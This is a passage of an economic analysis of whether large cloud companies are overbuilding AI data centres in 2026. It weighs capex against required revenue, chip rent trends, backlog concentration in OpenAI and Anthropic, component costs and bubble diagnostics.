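The four largest companies' $730 billion of capex in 2026 requires about $205 billion of revenue a year if the chips last six years and $287 billion if they last three. Some of that revenue can come from retail or advertising, since part of the capex has nothing to do with AI. But the companies will need additional revenue for whatever they spend in 2027.

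### Published estimates

JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that the AI industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on its investments through 2030. By the method above, the four companies would need about $660 billion a year for their spending from 2024 to 2027 alone, if Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 is right. JPMorgan's figure now looks too low, mainly because the companies are spending much more than analysts expected a year ago.

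Dubach cites two other estimates of the revenue needed. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia put it at $600 billion a year, and the consulting firm Bain put it at $2 trillion by 2030. Bain expected at most $1.2 trillion even if businesses adopted AI very quickly, leaving a gap of at least $800 billion.

These estimates are hard to compare, partly because they count revenue at different points. If an AI developer spends half its revenue on computing and pays a cloud company $28 billion for it, the developer needs $56 billion from its customers. An estimate for the whole AI industry should therefore be higher than one for the cloud companies alone.

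Treating all capex as short-lived also overstates yearly depreciation. Dubach calculates $115 billion to $140 billion a year on $690 billion of capex, which amounts to writing off everything, including the buildings, over five or six years. With the asset mix used here, yearly depreciation would be about $84 billion.

LPL's analysts instead estimated what return the cloud businesses would make if revenue grew at various rates. They measured return on invested capital, which is operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in the business. That return was 16.7% in 2025. The 2030 revenue figures below apply the analysts' growth rates to the three cloud businesses' combined 2025 revenue of roughly $278 billion.

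| LPL scenario | Revenue growth per year | Revenue in 2030 | Return in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand and more efficient use of equipment | 34% | $1.2 trillion | 22.9% |
| Analysts' consensus | 34% | $1.2 trillion | 17.1% |
| Weaker demand, companies cut spending | 22% | $750 billion | 8.7% |
| Weak demand, companies can't cut costs | 18% | $630 billion | 4.7% |

In the third scenario, which LPL considers realistic, the cloud businesses' revenue almost triples in five years, but the return falls by about half. Much of the fall comes from depreciation, which grows from 17% of revenue to 43% because the companies have already bought equipment for customers who don't come. The fourth scenario meets the strict definition of overbuilding because its return is 4.7%, which LPL expects to be below what investors require.

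### What would be left after a bust

If a company spent $100 billion and then stopped, chips would soon make up little of the remaining value. The table assumes that each asset's value falls by a fixed amount every year.

| $ billion | New | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 65 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Buildings and cooling | 25 | 22 | 19 |
| Power connections | 10 | 9 | 8 |
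| Data centre, total | 100 | 63.5 | 27 |
| Fibre, for comparison | 100 | 88 | 76 |

These are accounting values, and a bust would push market prices far below them. American telecom companies sold international networks for about 13 cents on the dollar when the fibre still had most of its life left. A long-lived asset stays useful to somebody, but its first owner may not recover the investment.

Power connections would probably hold their value best. They take years to obtain, and a factory or another data centre nearby could use the electricity. Nandlall (2026) suggests in *What will an AI crash look like?* that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy such assets cheaply after a crash.

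The useful life of a data centre building is less certain. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different buildings, power supplies and cooling, so an old data centre might need expensive changes before anyone could use it. Its tenant may also have left. Leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but Fortune (2026) reported in February that hyperscalers were asking for shorter first terms because the equipment inside lasts only four to six years. A landlord whose tenant leaves has no guaranteed rent from a building with decades of life left.

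Unfinished buildings are even worse, because they earn nothing until someone pays to finish them. At the end of 2025, Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, nearly as much as the $55.6 billion its completed buildings had cost.

In a glut, chips would lose the most value, first because rents would fall and then because the chips would age. Their short life would help end the glut, since surplus chips eventually leave the market. Surplus fibre kept prices down for years because it didn't wear out. Clearing the surplus chips would still take a while, because the four companies have spent more in 2025 and 2026 than in the previous four years combined. If servers last six years, most of theirs would still be running in 2030.

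## Is there evidence of overbuilding so far?

There are few signs so far that the hyperscalers have overbuilt. Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first, and Microsoft still had more demand than it could meet. But in November rents for AI chips fell from very high levels, and some AI companies started trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

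Overbuilding should show up in five kinds of data. Utilisation, the share of time servers are in use, would fall. Server rents would drop by more than the arrival of better chips could explain. Customers would cancel orders, the backlog would shrink, and companies would write down the value of their equipment. Rents are the most likely early warning because they can react within weeks, while write-downs can take years.

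### Chip rents

Parekh uses an index of actual rental deals from the data firm Ornn to list how far rents for three Nvidia GPU models had fallen from their autumn peaks by late November. The hourly rents for the B300 and B200 come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the hourly rent for the H200 comes from Parekh.

| Nvidia chip | Fall from autumn peak | Rent per hour, late November | Change in the week to 28 November |
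|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 24% | $10.85 | –5.7% |
| B200 | 9% | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| H200 | 16% | $6.53 | up |

The newest of the three chips, the B300, lost the most value. The arrival of better chips doesn't explain this well, because it should hurt the value of the oldest chips most. Some customers may be waiting for Nvidia's next generation, which will arrive in large numbers in 2027. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that more chips became available to rent.

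Rents are still high. Even after its fall, the B200 cost 48% more to rent than in late August. Jeff Currie worried that builders were too confident of getting $1 to $2 an hour, but the B200 rents for almost five times the top of that range.

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and others, made the most conspicuous price cut. It lowered the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers were already paying about the lower price, so the cut removed a premium that small customers had paid during the shortage. Musk replied that only deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper. He also said that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and that SpaceX's average rent was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average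 GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but the average could rise even as small clusters got cheaper.

Supply will keep growing. A new American rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, so more of those chips may go to the United States. JPMorgan estimated in June that suppliers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. If demand grows by less than the 43% increase in shipments projected for 2027, rents will probably fall further.

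### Idle servers, lost orders and write-downs

The hyperscalers don't publish utilisation figures, so the evidence on idle servers comes mostly from people who trade them. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers quoted in another of its articles, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, pointed to AI startups that seem to have rented too many. A startup that sublets its servers still has to pay the hyperscaler or landlord it rents from, so this kind of surplus can grow for a while before it affects a cloud company's revenue.

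The largest lost order so far is a lease for about 50,000 H200 chips at SpaceX, which Anthropic reportedly does not plan to renew. SpaceX is already offering the chips to other customers for about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rate. At that price they would bring in about $180 million a month. Anthropic will pay SpaceX far more under their main agreement, $3.1 billion a month from December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026).

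The main agreement is a bigger risk. Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and from early 2027 the agreement can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the agreement would not last beyond the middle of next year, but Musk says Anthropic told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale.

SemiAnalysis has also cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips, from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion for 2028 and from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion for 2030 (马, 2026, *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*). It blamed weaker growth in demand, more cautious lenders and shareholders, and American election results that will make data centres harder to build. Under the new forecast, spending still grows by about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030, down from 21% in the old one. SemiAnalysis said it did not expect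 demand for AI computing to collapse.

Write-downs have been small. Amazon's charge of about $920 million for retiring equipment early was less than 1% of its 2025 capex. But write-downs are a poor test of overbuilding in the strict sense. Under American accounting rules, a company that is still using an asset writes it down only if the cash it expects from the asset, added up without interest, is less than the asset's recorded value. The $100 server whose rent fell to $20 a year would still bring in $100 over five years, so its owner wouldn't have to write it down.

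### Growth in cloud revenue

Google Cloud's revenue grew by 63% in the first quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third, compared with a year earlier. Growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose from 40% to 48%. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's Amy Hood said in October (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

The increase in cloud revenue is large even compared with the companies' capex. Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026) reports first-quarter revenue of $37.6 billion at Amazon Web Services, $34.7 billion at Microsoft's cloud segment and $20 billion at Google Cloud. Together the three businesses took in about $24 billion more than a year earlier, or $96 billion at an annual rate. That is 28% of the $345 billion their parent companies spent on capex in 2025, about the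 share needed for a 10% return if chips last six years.

This comparison is approximate, because some of the capital spending paid for warehouses or servers for Google Search, and some of the new revenue came from older equipment. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also face a harder test next year. They plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, so by the same reasoning they need to add about $166 billion of annual revenue.

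Higher prices account for some of the growth. *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) points out that all three companies have raised prices or added AI features to subscriptions that customers already had. A cloud company that charges 20% more for the same servers reports 20% more revenue without any increase in use.

Reports of shortage also have more than one cause. Large power transformers take about 128 weeks to arrive, and the International Energy Agency estimates that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects worldwide. A cloud company may be unable to fill its orders because it can't get its servers connected to the grid.

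Shortages can exaggerate demand, too. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that customers may order twice as much as they need while supplies are tight. For example, a startup that needs 1,000 chips and expects to get half of what it asks for might order 2,000. If supply then improves, the startup either cancels half the order or ends up with 1,000 spare chips to sublet. The brokers' reports from this autumn fit that explanation, but nobody has measured how common double ordering is.

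### How much of the backlog comes from two customers?

The backlog has grown very quickly. Google's nearly doubled in three months, from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $460 billion.

| Spring 2026 | Backlog, $ billion | What is known about the largest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 625 | OpenAI had over 40% in January |
| Oracle | about 550 | OpenAI signed a $300 billion deal in September 2025 |
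| Google | 460 | Anthropic has committed to use up to a million of Google's chips |
| Amazon | 364 | Excludes a later $100 billion contract with Anthropic |

Oracle's figure is the Economist's $2 trillion total minus the other three figures. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle alone come to about $550 billion, more than a quarter of the total.

Anthropic's share is harder to work out. The company disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a 2 November securities filing reported by Fortune. If half of that is owed to these four cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about half of the $2 trillion. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's figure is from the autumn and the backlog has probably grown since spring.

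Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it can meet them only if it keeps growing fast. Telecom equipment makers also relied on customers' promises in 2000, and many of those customers went bankrupt.

### Zitron's argument about concentration

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, argues that the cloud companies' growth is not evidence of broad demand. He says the "vast majority" of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which lose money and depend on cash from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. He counts $10 billion from Google and $5 billion from Amazon for Anthropic in seven months, and $50 billion from Amazon for OpenAI.

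The first part of the argument is hard to check because the cloud companies don't report their AI revenue separately. In the spring Microsoft said its AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, but it gave no update in July.

Microsoft said in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading AI developers. If its cloud revenue grew by 40%, from $100 to $140, and those developers supplied $14 of the $140, they would account for only 35% of the growth even if they had spent nothing the year before. That contradicts Zitron, at least for Microsoft. However, Microsoft usually counts Office subscriptions as cloud revenue, so the developers' share of Azure revenue is probably higher.

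Zitron may be right about the cloud companies as a group. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, most of which probably went on computing. The three largest cloud businesses' combined quarterly revenue grew by about $24 billion in the year to the first quarter, and by more since. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending together could make up more than half of that growth, even after subtracting what Anthropic paid SpaceX.

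The second part of Zitron's argument has aged badly for Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In one quarter, its customers paid it more than Google and Amazon had invested in the seven months that Zitron counted. Its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs, and it had made an operating profit the quarter before. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.)

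The filing is less encouraging about the future. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. Those rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Still, if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be almost five times as large after a year.

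Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The high rents that seem good for data centre owners were therefore hurting one of their best customers.

Zitron's concern about concentration remains reasonable even though Anthropic has paying customers. Microsoft has reserved some of its newest data centres for OpenAI, and Amazon built a huge site in Indiana for Anthropic. If either AI company left, its cloud provider could rent the servers to others, but it would have to find many tenants at once.

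### Are investors paying for the profits?

In August, Torsten Slok calculated operating margins for four groups of companies. Makers of chips and equipment had the highest, at 41%, and developers of AI models and applications had the lowest, at –59%. Slok concluded that the boom's profits were "funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*).

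At a margin of –59%, a developer spends $159 for every $100 it takes in. Customers therefore pay for 63% of its costs and investors for 37%, so Slok exaggerates if the remark is about developers' spending. The remark is closer to the truth if it is about profits. If all $159 went to chipmakers with a 41% margin, they would earn $65 and the developer would lose $59, leaving a combined profit of only $6 from real customers.

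Real developers also pay staff and landlords, and hyperscalers buy most of their chips with money from customers who are paying for advertising and software, not AI. Slok's margin figures predate Anthropic's third quarter, when the company's operating margin was about –3%. OpenAI's finances matter just as much, given its share of the backlog.

Falling token prices could make the developers' position worse. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for AI use. According to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), chip rents have risen this year, while cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic have caused token prices to plunge. Since late August, rents for B200 chips have risen by 48% and Anthropic's token prices have fallen by 49%, according to Parekh.

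A developer that sold $100 of tokens in August and paid $50 to rent the chips that produced them would now get $51 for the same tokens and pay $74 for the same chips. To keep chip costs at half of revenue, it would need almost three times as many tokens from each chip. Better software and models can provide some of that increase, and many developers have long contracts at older rents, so the pressure on margins is less severe than in this example.

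Optimists reply with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. AI use has surged as prices have fallen, but Phillips reports that businesses' spending on AI has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, said the businesses that use AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, partly because cheap models can now do much of the work.

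Chip rents can stay above what developers' token sales can cover only while developers have investors' money to spend or find ways to use fewer chips. Overbuilding could therefore happen even if AI use doesn't fall.

### Higher prices for the same equipment

Capex in dollars overstates how much computing capacity the companies have added, because components have become much more expensive. Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory in servers, rose by about 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and the research firm TrendForce projected a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second. Together, those increases would roughly triple the price in six months.

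Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending for 2026 to higher component prices. Without that $25 billion, its planned spending would be 40% higher than in 2025 instead of 61%. Amazon and Meta gave similar reasons for raising their plans.

| $ billion | 2025 capex | 2026 plan | Rise | Due to dearer components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (April plan) | 118 | 190 | 72 | 25 |
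| Amazon (July plan) | 135 | 220 | 85 | up to 20 |
| Meta (April midpoint) | 72 | 135 | 63 | up to 10 |
| Total | 325 | 545 | 220 | up to 55 |

Up to a quarter of the three companies' planned increase therefore buys no extra computing power. The true share could be higher, because their earlier plans may already have allowed for some price rises.

Shipments of chips and servers are also growing more slowly than spending. JPMorgan estimates that AI chip shipments will rise by 61% in 2026, while the four largest hyperscalers' capex rises by about 78%. TrendForce expects total server shipments to grow by only 13%, a forecast it cut from 20% because of parts shortages. But newer chips are more powerful, so computing power is growing faster than the number of chips.

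Higher component prices make a glut of servers less likely, but they make it harder for each server to earn back its price. If higher memory prices raise the cost of the $100 server to $115, it has to earn about $30 a year instead of $26 to return 10%. If memory prices then fall, a competitor can buy the same server for $100 and undercut the first owner, who will have overpaid even if demand is as strong as expected.

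### Formal diagnoses

Two studies have tried to judge the boom more systematically. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides investment cycles into four phases. In the "build" phase, companies invest more because new projects promise higher returns. In the "stretch" phase, they keep increasing investment even though central banks are raising interest rates. In the "overshoot" phase, the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. In the "digest" phase, companies invest less to work through the surplus.

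S&P Global measures investment intensity by dividing capex by depreciation, and finds that the ratio has passed its peaks in earlier cycles, including the dot-com boom. The ratio mainly shows how fast companies are expanding. A firm that bought one $100 server every year, and depreciated each evenly over five years, would have a ratio of five in its first year and one in its fifth, whether or not the servers were a good investment.

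More reassuringly, the study found that S&P 500 companies held cash equal to 330% of their yearly capex in 2021, three times the level at the dot-com peak, though they have been using it up since. S&P Global concludes that the current boom does not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. It says the main danger is a switch from cash to debt before the returns arrive. The hyperscalers' shrinking free cash flow suggests that this switch has begun.

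Overshoot is hard to recognise at the time because it depends on the return on the latest investment, while companies report average returns. Suppose a cloud business has $100 of older data centres earning $17 a year and adds $100 of new ones earning $5 a year. Its average return is 11%, which looks healthy if capital costs 8%, but it should not have built the new data centres, which return only 5%. LPL estimates that large cloud businesses earned 16.7% on their capital in 2025, but their newest data centres could already be earning too little.

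Wang and Chen approach the question through asset prices. Their method has five parts:

- Find out how much of each company's business depends on AI.
- Estimate what the company is worth from its expected cash flows, and compare this with its price. The gap, which they call residual exuberance, is log(price) – log(estimated value). A share worth $100 that trades at $150 scores 0.41.
- Test whether the price is growing explosively. One test checks whether a higher price today tends to be followed by a larger rise tomorrow, and another looks for faster-than-exponential growth with ever quicker swings.
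- Measure hype, using news coverage, investor sentiment and sales of new shares.
- Check whether capex can pay for itself. AI revenue each year should at least equal capex divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs, plus the required return on the capital invested.

The results would place each part of the industry in one of four classes: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in private AI developers, applications with little profit and speculative data centre projects, and the least in established infrastructure companies with high revenue and margins.

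That conclusion is a judgement based on other people's research, because Wang and Chen propose the tests without running them. The tests would also be hard to apply to a company like Anthropic, since the paper recognises that prices can rise explosively because the underlying business is growing explosively. Most of the method is designed to detect overpriced shares, which can exist without overbuilding, and only the last part deals with whether the data centres will be profitable.

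### Why companies keep building

A company may have good reasons to build even if it expects the industry to overbuild. Wang and Chen call part of the hyperscalers' capex "defensive" because a cloud company that can't supply enough computing may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers to a rival. Customers who move their data and software to another cloud are expensive to win back.

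The table below shows the choice facing one of two competing cloud companies. The figures are invented, and each shows the company's gain or loss compared with today.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | +$10 | –$10 |
| Company builds | +$15 | –$5 |

If its rival holds back, a company earns $15 by building and $10 by holding back. If the rival builds, the company loses $5 by building and $10 by holding back. Each company is better off building whatever the other does, so both build and lose $5 each, even if they forecast the glut perfectly. Each would have gained $10 if both had held back, but competition law prevents them from agreeing to do so.

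Optimism about market share makes the problem worse. If five companies each build enough for 30% of the market, together they will have capacity for 150% of it, even if each has forecast the size of the market correctly.

The companies also face public pressure to build fast. Musk recently mocked slower cloud companies as "hyposcalers". But investors sometimes press them to slow down. Meta's shares fell by about 6% in April after it added $10 billion to its spending forecast, and Alphabet's fell by almost 13% in one day in October, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

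Executives don't describe their spending as defensive. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in July that the company had a "clear line of sight to strong financial returns", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America's biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It's risky for everyone*. His case depends on sustained demand from businesses. One sign of that demand is that, by the spring, customers had reserved nearly all of the 2026 supply of Amazon's newest AI chip. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, says designing its own chips and models gives Google a cost advantage, so it may be able to make money at prices that would ruin a competitor.

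Critics answer that current orders are a poor guide to prices several years from now, especially when much of the demand comes from companies that still need outside money. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned that disappointing returns could cause investors to withdraw suddenly and turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust". Suppliers that had borrowed to expand would then struggle to repay their loans. A cost advantage like Google's helps one company survive a glut but doesn't make a glut less likely.

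Even analysts at the same bank disagree about whether the spending is justified. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said in the spring that "the bear thesis is garbage" because revenue growth justified the spending. A few months later Christopher Wood, the bank's global head of equity strategy, said it was "not clear to me these guys are going to make money on it". Thill was talking about revenue and Wood about profit, and so far the companies have provided much better evidence of revenue than of profit.
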